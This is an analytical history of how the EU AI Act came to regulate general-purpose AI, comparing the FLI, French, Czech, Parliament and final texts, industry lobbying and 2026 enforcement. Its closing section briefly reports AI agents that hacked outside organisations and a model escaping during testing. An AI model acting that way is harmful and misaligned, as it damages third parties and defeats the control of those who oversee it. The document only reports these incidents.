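The Future of Life Institute had published its own Articles 4a, 4b and 4c, first in its paper of March and then in its paper of May. The French articles had the same numbers and went in the same general direction. Their contents differed a good deal:

| | FLI's draft | French text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system "able to perform" general functions, with multiple intended and unintended purposes | A system "intended by the provider" to perform general functions |
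| Systems covered | All general-purpose systems | Those that may be used as high-risk systems or in them |
| Requirements | Article 15 in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible" | Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15, and part of Article 13 |
| Assessment | An outside body, before sale | The provider itself |
| Exceptions | None | Providers that exclude high-risk uses in good faith; small and medium-sized firms |

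Both drafts required developers to register their systems in the EU database, give their customers information and watch for new risks after sale. The Future of Life Institute also wanted developers to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. The French text covered much of this by requiring them to consider possible high-risk uses.

France was stricter than FLI in some respects. FLI made only Article 15 fully binding and required compliance with the rest as far as possible, so a developer could have argued that examining a vast training text for bias was impossible. France made the articles on risk management, data and documentation binding, subject to the state of the art. However, FLI also covered logs and human oversight, which France left out.

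The French text also set out shared responsibility more clearly than FLI's proposal. FLI explained that both the original developer and the company adapting its system should count as providers, but its draft Article 4c said the developer would be the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply". Under the Commission's Article 28, a company that changed a system's purpose could replace the original provider. A developer could therefore have read FLI's wording as ending its responsibility in exactly the cases where FLI wanted it to continue. Under the French text, the developer kept its duties when another company built a high-risk product on its system.

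The two proposals differed most on outside assessment. FLI wanted an independent body to check the developer's quality management system and technical documentation before any general-purpose system went on sale. The French text let the developer assess itself, under a lighter procedure than the maker of a hiring tool had to follow. FLI's proposal also had no equivalent of the French text's two exceptions. Its Article 4c made more companies responsible, while the French Article 4c released some from responsibility.

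The matching numbers are weak evidence that France copied FLI. The law's opening provisions ended with Article 4 and the bans began with Article 5, so any rules on general-purpose systems placed between them had to be numbered from 4a. FLI also knew by May that France might move the Slovenian article to 4a, and its paper that month referred to parliamentary amendments to "Article 4a/52a", as if both numbers were already in use. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) dates that paper to 1 May, twelve days before the French text. FLI could have taken the number from the presidency, directly or through someone else in Brussels.

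France could also have taken the article numbers from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's March paper has the same draft articles as the May paper, with the same numbers, and is dated at least six weeks before the French text. But FLI did not say when it first heard of the presidency's plans, so the dates alone do not show whether either took the numbers from the other.

The wording does not suggest copying either. The two definitions are most alike in their lists of functions, which FLI and France both took from the Slovenian recital. FLI kept the recital's final "etc.", which France replaced with "and others". The French drafters used "intended by the provider" where FLI had "able to perform", and wrote most of Article 4b as references to selected paragraphs of the existing high-risk chapter. Officials who knew that chapter well could have written the article without FLI's draft,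 though they may have taken from the draft the idea that developers should have duties at all.

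## June to December 2022: industry opposition and the Czech text

Czechia took over the Council presidency on 1 July 2022 and planned to have ministers adopt a general approach in December. It inherited the French articles on general-purpose systems, which required developers to meet some of the high-risk requirements before selling in the EU. Before ministers adopted the text, technology companies, trade associations and the US government argued that developers should not have these duties at all. Ministers kept the requirements in the text they adopted, but the requirements would not apply until the Commission had adapted them.

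### The July draft

The Czech presidency began with other disputes. In June, the Council of the EU circulated an options paper that asked governments to choose between solutions to four problems. For two of them, the options included secondary legislation by the Commission, known as implementing acts. One act could specify which programming techniques counted as AI, and another could clarify when a system's output mattered enough to a decision to make the system high-risk. Governments discussed the paper on 5 July, and the presidency put both ideas into its second compromise text, which the working party discussed on 20 July.

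That text left the duties on developers of general-purpose systems as France had written them, so the requirements still applied directly. Governments had until 2 September to comment in writing. Italy's comments, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), propose changes to many provisions but leave the rows for Articles 4a to 4c empty. Italy therefore did not ask in writing for the change that followed three weeks later.

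### What the companies and the US government wrote

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, about a month after France circulated its text. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, quoted in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), OpenAI was worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk and that more systems would fall into that class by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company did not explain what good regulation would look like.

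OpenAI responded in September with a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials, which it said EU policymakers had requested. OpenAI accepted that customers could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways but argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. It listed its safety measures, such as a ban on generating images of specific individuals and work on tools to detect AI-made images. It also wanted to be able to make safety updates to its systems quickly, without a lengthy assessment first. Quick updates would protect people from newly discovered flaws, but an update to GPT-3 could also suddenly change the scores given by a ten-person firm's GPT-3-based CV-screening tool.

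In the white paper, OpenAI also asked legislators to keep some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a later exemption, for systems that merely help people make decisions, closely matched what OpenAI wanted. But the Czech text of July already had a similar exemption, for output that was "purely accessory" to a decision, so the September paper cannot be the reason the Council's draft included one.

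In April, before the French text existed, Google vice president Marian Croak had told a Politico conference that general-purpose models should not have to comply with the high-risk rules, according to Schyns. Google sponsored the event, and two of Parliament's negotiators, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, took part. On 11 July, Google argued in written feedback to the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". It said the requirements on data governance, transparency and what Schyns calls "human governance" would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice. If Google meant human oversight, it was objecting to a requirement that France had left out of its text.

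In an open letter to the Czech presidency in autumn 2022, Microsoft said it saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a developer could not comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. The trade association DigitalEurope wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract.

On 27 September, ten trade associations urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped to create in 1988, led the statement. According to BSA (2022), the rules would overturn the law's risk-based approach, put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow the adoption of AI in Europe.

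The US government sent the Czech presidency a non-paper, an informal document for discussion, titled *US non paper on AI Act* (2022). It warned that risk-management duties for all providers of general-purpose AI would be very burdensome, technically difficult and sometimes impossible, and it asked legislators to distinguish the original developer from the organisation that chooses a high-risk use. It also raised other subjects, such as changes to a clause on cooperation with foreign law enforcement. Schyns dates the paper to September, but the title of the copy that Open Future hosts begins with 221024, which probably stands for 24 October.

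### Who can judge the risk

All these papers rely on the argument that a general-purpose system's risk depends on how it is used, so only the company that chooses the use can judge that risk.

The CV-screening tool shows why this is a serious argument. Testing whether GPT-3 is accurate enough to rank nurses requires nurses' CVs, the hospital's criteria and a view on how many good candidates the hospital can accept missing. The ten-person firm can get all of these from its customer. OpenAI would need the equivalent for exam marking, credit scoring, asylum decisions and every other use in Annex III, although most of its customers do none of these things. Under the French text, OpenAI would therefore have had to design tests for situations it had never seen. Engler and Renda's CEPS paper described seven ways in which companies divide the work on an AI product, which is another reason to doubt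 that one fixed division of duties would suit them all.

But the argument does not justify leaving developers without any duties. A developer can record where its training data came from, test whether its model resists attack and describe the model's known weaknesses without knowing what a customer will build. Microsoft therefore exaggerated when it claimed that a developer could not comply with any of the requirements. In its white paper, OpenAI described how it managed risks from "the general purpose nature" of its systems and called its approach industry-leading, which also counts against Microsoft's claim. Leufer complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about these measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum. OpenAI could fairly reply that the high-risk chapter's requirements went well beyond the measures it had listed.

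The industry's argument about small companies was weaker. BSA claimed that both large and small developers would face requirements that were "sometimes technically insurmountable". Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed BSA's statement and said that many European start-ups would be in scope too. But the French text had exempted small and medium-sized developers from Article 4b, and the Czech presidency kept that exemption. The small companies with the most to lose built products on other companies' models, and they would gain from duties on the developers of those models. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign the statement. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small companies.

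### Open-source developers

The objection about open-source software had more independent support. On 24 August, the American think tank Brookings (2022) published an analysis that called the Council's plan to regulate open-source general-purpose AI unusual and harmful. It argued that legal liability would discourage people from releasing such models, so large technology companies would have even more control over AI and researchers would lose models they need in order to study how the technology works. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download that month.

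OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 through its API and does not publish the model, so it can see what customers send and can close an account. Open-source developers who publish a model for download have no such control, and often no income from the model to pay for compliance work. GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper of 20 October, stressed how many people the rules might affect. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, counted more than 22 million developers in Europe among its users. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the paper was not independent of the campaign against the rules, but the problem it described was real.

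However, a defect in a free model spreads to other products just as a defect in a paid one does. An exemption for everything with an open licence would also have let a large company avoid the duties by publishing its model under such a licence.

In November, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, proposed a narrower exemption in *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI systems* (Mozilla, 2022). It would cover open-source models only if their developers did not offer them as a commercial service and gave downstream companies the information they needed to comply. This was a better rule than a blanket exemption because it kept the protection that mattered most to companies like the ten-person firm. The firm could already run its own tests on a published model, and Mozilla's condition would also give it the documentation.

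The Council did not adopt this exemption. Its final definition covered general-purpose systems however their providers released them, "including as open source software". Some volunteers might still have fallen outside the rules, because the definition of placing a system on the market required a commercial activity, even if the product was free. But the rules also applied to anyone who put a system into service, and that definition did not mention commercial activity. A university group that posted a model online would have found it hard to tell whether it had obligations.

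### Civil society and shared responsibility

The Future of Life Institute had published its own draft articles that spring. In the autumn, it organised a joint letter from a broader group. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) dates the letter to 25 October and reports that ten civil-society organisations backed it, including EDRi, Access Now and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. The organisations wanted developers to have duties before their systems went on sale, and to share responsibility with deployers according to each party's control, resources and capabilities.

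The letter answered the industry's claim about burden by arguing that the duties would fall on the handful of very well-resourced companies that developed these systems, and that a single system could be the foundation of several hundred products. This was roughly true of the largest language models, but as Mozilla pointed out, the Council's definition also covered many ordinary cloud services, such as those that detect objects in images. The letter's argument therefore supported duties for the developers of a few very large models better than it supported the Council's text.

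Mozilla's brief dealt most directly with who could judge the risk. Mozilla accepted that a developer cannot test a model properly without knowing the context of use, and that a downstream company cannot document training data it has never seen. It therefore proposed giving each duty to whichever company could fulfil it. In its example, which is close to the CV-screening tool, an employer rents a model through an API to summarise job applicants' writing samples, and fine-tunes it on samples from earlier applicants. The developer would meet every requirement it could and undergo a conformity assessment. The employer would test the system in realistic conditions and make sure that people oversaw it. Where the developer could not comply because it did not know the exact use, it would have to give the employer the information needed to comply.

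This was close to the French approach, but Mozilla objected to the exception in Article 4c for developers that excluded high-risk uses. Mozilla could accept implementing acts for the finer details, provided the law itself divided the responsibilities and made sure somebody met every requirement. It warned the Council not to treat delegation to the Commission as "an easy way out".

### The change of 23 September

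On 23 September, the Council of the EU circulated the part of the Czech presidency's third compromise text that dealt with general-purpose systems. The high-risk requirements would no longer apply to these systems directly. Developers would have to comply only after the Commission adopted an implementing act that specified and adapted the requirements.

The presidency said it wanted to tailor the requirements to the specific characteristics of general-purpose systems. The Commission would base its act on a detailed impact assessment and consider technical feasibility and developments in technology and the market. However, only the presidency's cover note mentions the impact assessment. Article 4b and the recital on general-purpose systems do not, so those provisions would not have required the Commission to carry one out.

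The Czech presidency lengthened the list of requirements but postponed applying them. France had chosen particular articles, leaving out automatic logs and human oversight. The new Article 4b referred to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, which includes both. The Commission could have asked more of OpenAI than France had, or adapted the requirements until little was left of them, so governments were agreeing to the procedure without knowing its result.

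Other changes in the same draft made the articles stricter. The presidency replaced the ambiguous "any" in Article 4c with "all", so a developer had to exclude every high-risk use to avoid Article 4b. A developer that detected or heard about misuse now had to take proportionate measures even if the misuse was not a statistically significant trend. The presidency also changed the exemption for small and medium-sized companies so that larger firms could not use smaller partners or subsidiaries to avoid the rules.

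The fourth compromise text, which the Council of the EU circulated on 19 October, changed these articles less. It added the structure of the AI value chain to the matters the Commission had to consider, and introduced fines for breaches by providers of general-purpose systems. The presidency said it had left the fines out of the previous draft by mistake. The working party discussed the text on 25 October and 8 November.

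### The final Articles 4a to 4c

The articles in the final text, which the Council of the EU dated 25 November, work as follows:

- **Article 4a.** The bans and the disclosure duties apply to general-purpose systems. Their providers can also join regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise the testing of new systems, and adopt voluntary codes of conduct. Otherwise only Article 4b applies.
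- **Article 4b, requirements.** A system that may be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, must meet the high-risk requirements from the date on which the Commission's implementing acts apply. The Commission must adopt these acts no later than 18 months after the law enters into force.
- **Article 4b, administrative duties.** From that same date, the provider must assess its own system, register it, attach the CE mark and monitor the system after sale.
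- **Article 4b, cooperation.** Providers must cooperate with companies that use their systems for high-risk purposes and give them the necessary information, while protecting trade secrets as appropriate. The Commission may adopt further implementing acts on what they have to share.
- **Article 4c.** None of Article 4b applies to a provider that excludes all high-risk uses in good faith. The exclusion fails if the provider has sufficient reason to think that people may misuse the system.

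The start date for the administrative duties was new. Under the September and October drafts, only the requirements were delayed until the Commission acted. Read literally, those drafts would have made a developer declare that its system conformed to requirements nobody had yet specified.

The deferral did not cover everything in Article 4b. The duty to cooperate has no such start date, so it would have applied along with the rest of the law even if the Commission had not adopted anything.

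Article 4b had no provision for the Commission missing the 18-month deadline. Since the requirements would apply only once the implementing acts did, developers would have faced no requirements during any delay. The acts also needed the support of a committee of national officials, who would vote on the Commission's drafts under the procedure named in Article 4b. The presidency presented this as an advantage, because member states would keep the "final say". Parliament would have had no vote on the details.

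### The CV-screening tool under the final text

The ten-person firm would still have been the provider of a hiring tool, with all the high-risk duties. A new exemption in the final text might have helped it, because a system in a listed area was not high-risk if its output was purely accessory to the decision. The firm could have argued that a recruiter made the decision and the score was only an aid, but that argument would have been hard to sustain if the hospital invited only the nurses with the highest scores.

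If the high-risk rules started to apply while the Commission was late, the firm would have to document its tool, test it and account for its data. OpenAI would have to give the firm the necessary information, but it would not yet have to examine its training data for bias or write technical documentation containing that information. If the firm asked how OpenAI had checked the data, OpenAI could therefore answer that it had not. The firm would be better off than under the Slovenian exemption, which gave it no right to information, but worse off than under the French text, which would have required OpenAI to check the data and write the documentation first.

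If the Commission adopts its act on time, the firm's position depends on how strict the act is. It might require OpenAI to build in logging and oversight features, which Catelijne Muller of ALLAI thought downstream companies could not add themselves, or it might let OpenAI give only a short, general description of the training data.

OpenAI could still have avoided all of this by ruling out high-risk uses, and the firm would then have lost its right to information as well. But OpenAI would have had to be more careful than under the French text. If the firm had asked for documentation of GPT-3's training data so that it could sell a hiring tool, OpenAI would have known about at least one high-risk use, and a regulator could have treated that as a reason to reject the exclusion.

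The Czech text would also have helped the nurse somewhat. Suppose the hospital pastes her CV into GPT-3 from its own account, although OpenAI's instructions forbid this, and rejects her. The French text would not have required OpenAI to act, because one hospital's misuse was not a statistically significant trend. Under the Czech text, she could have reported the misuse to OpenAI, which, once "informed about market misuse", would have had to take proportionate measures, such as warning the hospital or closing its account. The Council had also made clear that anyone who suspected an infringement could complain to the national authority. Neither remedy would have helped her much unless she knew that the hospital had used GPT-3.

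### The text and the release of ChatGPT

The ambassadors examined the text on 18 November and unanimously agreed to send it to the ministers unchanged, as the Council of the EU recorded a week later. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, twelve days after the ambassadors agreed on the text (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The ministers adopted the text as their general approach on 6 December.

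ChatGPT therefore played no part in the drafting. The presidency had already circulated the decision to use implementing acts almost ten weeks before ChatGPT's release. The ministers could have reopened the articles in December, but they had only a week to judge a new product, and reopening a text that every ambassador had accepted would have risked the agreement. In the Council of the EU's press release on the day they adopted the text, Ivan Bartoš, a Czech deputy prime minister, praised the "delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023.

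### Whether the deferral was a win for industry

In its summary of Schyns's report, published in February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that industry lobbying had "generated the desired results", because both the Council and Parliament had postponed the discussion. Schyns wrote that the Council had decided to "kick the can down the road" for at least a year and a half.

There is some evidence for this view. Developers no longer faced a fixed list of requirements, and the Commission had to consider technical feasibility, a concern Google and the US government had raised. Companies would also get another chance to influence the rules, through a technical procedure that attracts less public attention. Lobbying in the Council is also hard to trace. As Schyns points out, national diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and the French and Czech representations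 in Brussels did not answer requests for comment.

But the dates make it hard to attribute the change to the known lobbying. The joint industry statement came out four days after the Czech text of 23 September, and the US paper came later still if it dates from October. OpenAI's white paper is from September and Microsoft's letter from the autumn, so either could have come before or after the change. Google's public remarks in April, OpenAI's June meeting and Google's July feedback came before it. But the April remarks predated even the French text, and in June and July the companies were addressing the Commission, not the Council. Company lobbyists probably made the same arguments to governments in private over the summer, but no published document shows what they asked for or who listened.

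Industry also did not get what it had asked for. Microsoft wanted no section on general-purpose AI, and BSA wanted the institutions to reject the proposals, but the Council kept the section, lengthened the list of requirements and added fines. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, still objected afterwards that broad regulation of general-purpose systems contradicted the law's risk-based approach. Some companies evidently thought that uncertain rules could be worse than known ones. The German digital association Bitkom (2022) criticised the deferral itself, arguing that the question was too important for companies to be left to "the EU's administrative body".

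The postponement may not have delayed anything either. Most of the law was not due to apply until at least two years after it entered into force, and the Commission had 18 months to adopt its implementing acts. If it had met that deadline and had not set a later starting date in the acts, developers could have faced the requirements as soon as anyone else did. Schyns described the wait as "at least" a year and a half, but 18 months was the most the Commission was allowed. Counted from December 2022, though, the wait would have been longer, because the law had not yet passed.

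The Czech presidency had its own reasons to choose an implementing act. It wanted an agreement by December, and in May some governments had wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law. With an implementing act, those governments could accept the section and still argue over its content in the committee. The presidency had used the same method in July for the definition of AI and the high-risk class, before most of the industry papers appeared. This looks like a presidency's standard way of closing a dispute, whoever raised the objection.

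The uncertainty was also real, because nobody in 2022 could say what level of accuracy a language model needed when its uses ranged from film summaries to asylum decisions. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes open licences, welcomed the promise of further care in its 13 December statement, *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI*, but warned that a long wait for technical details could itself discourage people from developing and sharing models.

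Deferral made sense for the requirements that depend on how a system is used, especially those on accuracy and suitable data. It was much harder to justify for documentation, which a developer can write without knowing its customers' plans. The Council could have made the documentation duty binding from the start and left only the other requirements to the Commission. It could also have made the French list apply if the Commission missed its deadline. With neither safeguard, developers would have benefited from every month of delay, while the ten-person firm would have been responsible for its hiring tool.

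## After ChatGPT: what the final law kept

Ministers adopted the Council's text in December 2022. Parliament settled its position in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. The Council had written rules for general-purpose systems and Parliament wrote rules for foundation models, so the negotiators had to combine two texts that regulated different things.

### Parliament's Article 28b

Members of Parliament had been arguing about general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, and ChatGPT intensified the debate. In March 2023 the lead rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to class AI systems as high-risk if they could produce complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". The objection was fair, because the proposal would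 have made ChatGPT a high-risk system even for a company using it to write recipes.

Parliament then gave up the idea that these systems were high-risk by default. Its new Article 28b put separate duties on developers of foundation models. Parliament took that term and most of its definition from the Stanford paper of August 2021. Developers had to show that they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to give downstream companies documentation and usable instructions. If a model generated content, its developer had to make clear that the content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

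Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the retreat from the high-risk label to lobbying. Members reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. The timing is consistent with that account, but the rapporteurs also needed votes from members who agreed with Voss, so the meetings alone do not explain the change. Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that the result was much narrower than the earlier work on general-purpose systems.

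### The three texts compared

The final rules are in Articles 51 to 55 of the 2024 Act. They differ from both earlier texts on most of the basic points:

| | Council's Article 4b (2022) | Parliament's Article 28b (2023) | Articles 51 to 55 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text regulates | General-purpose AI systems | Foundation models | General-purpose AI models |
| What triggers duties | A possible high-risk use, once the Commission has adapted the requirements | Offering a foundation model, with extra duties for generative ones | Offering a general-purpose model, with extra duties if it poses systemic risk |
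| Who checks | The developer, then national authorities | The developer, with help from independent experts, then national authorities | The developer, then the Commission's AI Office |
| Where the details come from | Implementing acts | Mostly the article itself | Mostly codes of practice |
| Main exceptions | Small and medium-sized firms; developers that exclude high-risk uses | None for small firms or open-source models | Open-source models, from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

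Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU in late 2023 and had to find a compromise. In a note to ambassadors dated 28 November, it said the two approaches covered different parts of the value chain but seemed to have the same aims. It attached a merged draft for negotiations due on 6 December.

The most important change from Article 4b was in what triggers a developer's duties. The Council's text would have imposed duties on OpenAI because somebody might use GPT-3 for hiring, whereas the final Act imposes them on a developer because its model can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers can describe a model and its training data without knowing who will use it, so Microsoft's objection that they could not comply without knowing a tool's purpose is much weaker.

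### What survived from 2022

The final law kept the term "general-purpose AI", although it now applies it mainly to models, and dropped Parliament's term "foundation model". General-purpose AI also still has its own part of the law, as it has had since the Slovenian draft of November 2021.

The duty to inform downstream companies survived in a stronger form. Article 4b required developers to provide the "necessary information". The draft from the Council of the EU's Spanish presidency was more specific. It required developers to give companies building on their models a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limits, and enough information to comply with the law. It also kept the Council's protection for trade secrets. But Parliament had wanted information for downstream companies too, so the duty could have reached the final law without Article 4b.

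The final law also nearly kept the Czech implementing acts. The November draft had a second set of rules, for general-purpose systems that organisations could use directly in at least one high-risk situation. Developers would have had to name those uses in their instructions and meet requirements that the Commission would adapt later, much as in Article 4b. The final 2024 Act dropped these rules but kept a trace of them in Article 75, which required national authorities to work with the AI Office if they suspected that such a system broke the Act's rules.

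The final law also kept part of the exception for developers that ruled out high-risk uses. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must help it with information and technical access. The original provider is exempt from that duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Unlike the exception in the Council's Article 4c, this exemption does not release the original provider from its duties as the developer of a model.

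### What was new

The final Act added a separate tier for the most capable models, which none of the 2022 drafts had. It calls them "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks. The tier addresses dangers from the model itself, whereas Article 4b addressed the danger that a model might end up in a faulty hiring tool.

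The Act presumes that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The presidency's November draft had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and had also included models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes 10^25 as a reported compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, with Parliament and the Commission on opposite sides. The number of business users remains in an annex as one of the criteria the Commission considers when it decides whether to place a model in the tier.

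Codes of practice were also new. A developer can use an approved code to show that it complies, and one that does not sign must show this another way. Neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed such codes, which seem to have come from a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments argued against binding rules for foundation models.

### The CV-screening tool under the final Act

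GPT-3 falls between the Act's two computing thresholds. A standard estimate of training computation is six times a model's parameter count multiplied by the number of text fragments it learned from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion fragments, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to guidelines summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. GPT-3 would therefore count as general-purpose, but its training took only about one-thirtieth of the computation needed to reach the systemic-risk threshold.

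If OpenAI released GPT-3 today, it would have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It would also have to tell the ten-person firm that sells the CV-screening tool about the model, including where the training data came from and how OpenAI selected the data. OpenAI could not avoid this duty by forbidding high-risk uses, as it could have under the French and Czech texts.

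However, the final Act requires less of OpenAI in another respect than earlier drafts did. The French draft of May 2022 would have made the company check GPT-3's training data for bias and test the model's accuracy, unless it had excluded high-risk uses. Under the Act, the developer of a model of GPT-3's size must describe its training data but need not check them for bias. The presidency's November draft would have made every developer evaluate its model, but the final text requires this only for models in the systemic-risk tier. The Act therefore leaves it largely to downstream companies to deal with biases such as GPT-3's association of Muslims with violence, which campaigners had used as an example since 2021.

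The firm would be worse off if it built its tool on a model that anyone can download. Chun and colleagues explain that developers of open models have to meet only the copyright and training-summary duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Mozilla had wanted this kind of exemption to apply only if developers gave downstream companies the information they needed. The Act requires developers to publish the model's parameters and details of its architecture and use, which helps with testing but may not tell the firm enough about the training data.

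The hospital that pastes CVs into a general-purpose system from its own account probably becomes a provider under Article 25, because it gives the system a high-risk purpose. This is close to the Slovenian rule of 2021 and burdens a personnel department just as much.

### ChatGPT's part in the final rules

Many accounts credit ChatGPT with bringing general-purpose AI into the Act. Chun and colleagues write that its release caught policymakers off guard and led to major changes, and that general-purpose systems were added in the December 2023 negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the Council's proposal to just after ChatGPT's launch, which is correct for the ministers' vote, but a reader could easily conclude that the Council was reacting to the chatbot.

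All three presidencies had written their rules on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, and Parliament had begun debating the subject, so ChatGPT did not introduce it to the negotiations.

ChatGPT more plausibly changed the content of the rules. In late 2022, the Council was willing to leave the requirements to a later technical procedure. A year later, negotiators wrote duties into the law, created a tier for the most capable models and gave a new EU office the power to enforce the rules. They probably would not have done all this so quickly for a technology that few voters had used.

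ChatGPT did not cause every later change to the draft law. Image generators, for example, were already in general use, so legislators might well have taken up copyright anyway.

### France's reversal

In May 2022, the French presidency proposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose systems. By November 2023, France, Germany and Italy were arguing that the EU should not impose "un-tested norms" on foundation models. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", together with model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do and how its developer tested it.

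When Mistral AI launched in May 2023, France gained a company to protect. The Paris start-up develops language models and raised €105 million. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Cédric O, a co-founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that the planned rules in effect prohibited European language models. O had been France's digital minister when the presidency circulated its draft on 13 May 2022. He also helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and liability.

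Still, France's reversal was smaller than it looks. A Council presidency is supposed to draft for all the governments, so the 2022 text may never have been French policy. That text also exempted small and medium-sized developers. Mistral, a new company with few staff and little turnover, would very probably have qualified despite the money it had raised. Parliament's Article 28b had no such exemption. A French official could therefore have supported the first text and opposed the second without changing their mind about small European developers.

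The resistance affected the result. The presidency's draft of 28 November included codes of practice and, in a footnote, a proposal to mention model cards in a recital. The presidency also told ambassadors that the obligations were "very limited". But the codes became a way to comply with the law, not the replacement for it that the three governments had wanted.

France held out longest. It still thought the systemic-risk threshold was too low and the copyright transparency rule too broad, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024). It gave way on both, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024.

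### Whether the 2022 text was necessary

If ChatGPT did not bring general-purpose AI into the Act, one could argue that the Council's earlier work made the later rules possible. A strong version of this argument is that negotiators could not have acted on general-purpose AI in 2023 without Article 4b.

The resistance from France, Germany and Italy in November 2023 gives this argument some support. A group of governments can block a Council vote if it has at least four members representing more than 35% of the EU's population. These three had about 47%, so they needed only one ally. If the Council had never agreed to regulate general-purpose AI, they could have argued that Parliament was introducing a new subject late in the negotiations. But all three had accepted a text with duties for developers in December 2022, which made it harder to argue that there should be none.

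The Council's text may also have made Parliament's easier for companies to accept. Corporate Europe Observatory found that, in papers sent to governments during the trilogues, Microsoft complained that the Council's approach would treat many low-risk systems as high-risk and welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach". Microsoft still wanted to weaken Article 28b, for instance by removing the references to independent experts. But companies had a reason to negotiate over Parliament's text rather than reject it, since rejecting it might have brought back Article 4b.

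The strong claim nevertheless fails, because negotiators could evidently add important rules that the Council had not drafted in 2022. Parliament proposed the summary of training content, which had no counterpart in Article 4b and became law over French objections. The computing threshold and the codes of practice were not in either institution's position. The Council's position did not bind governments either, since the presidency asked the ambassadors for a revised mandate days before the last round of talks.

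Parliament's debate in the summer of 2022 supports the same conclusion, because it shows that a second institution had taken up the subject before ChatGPT. It is not fully independent evidence, since members may have been partly following the Council. The rapporteurs' draft report of April 2022 had no amendments on general-purpose AI, and the French text appeared in May. The Council's early drafts probably made agreement easier and gave the final law some of its vocabulary. Without them, Parliament would still have had the motive and the legal means to propose rules after ChatGPT, but it would have found it harder to get governments to accept a whole chapter.

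### The rules in late 2026

The duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office instead held technical discussions with developers, and most developers of the most advanced models had signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026).

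Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, order developers to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the same access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and source code. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. If the ten-person firm complains that OpenAI has withheld information and the Commission opens a case, the Commission must hear the firm before closing the case.

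Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and followed several security incidents at large AI companies. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

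Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The doubt arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

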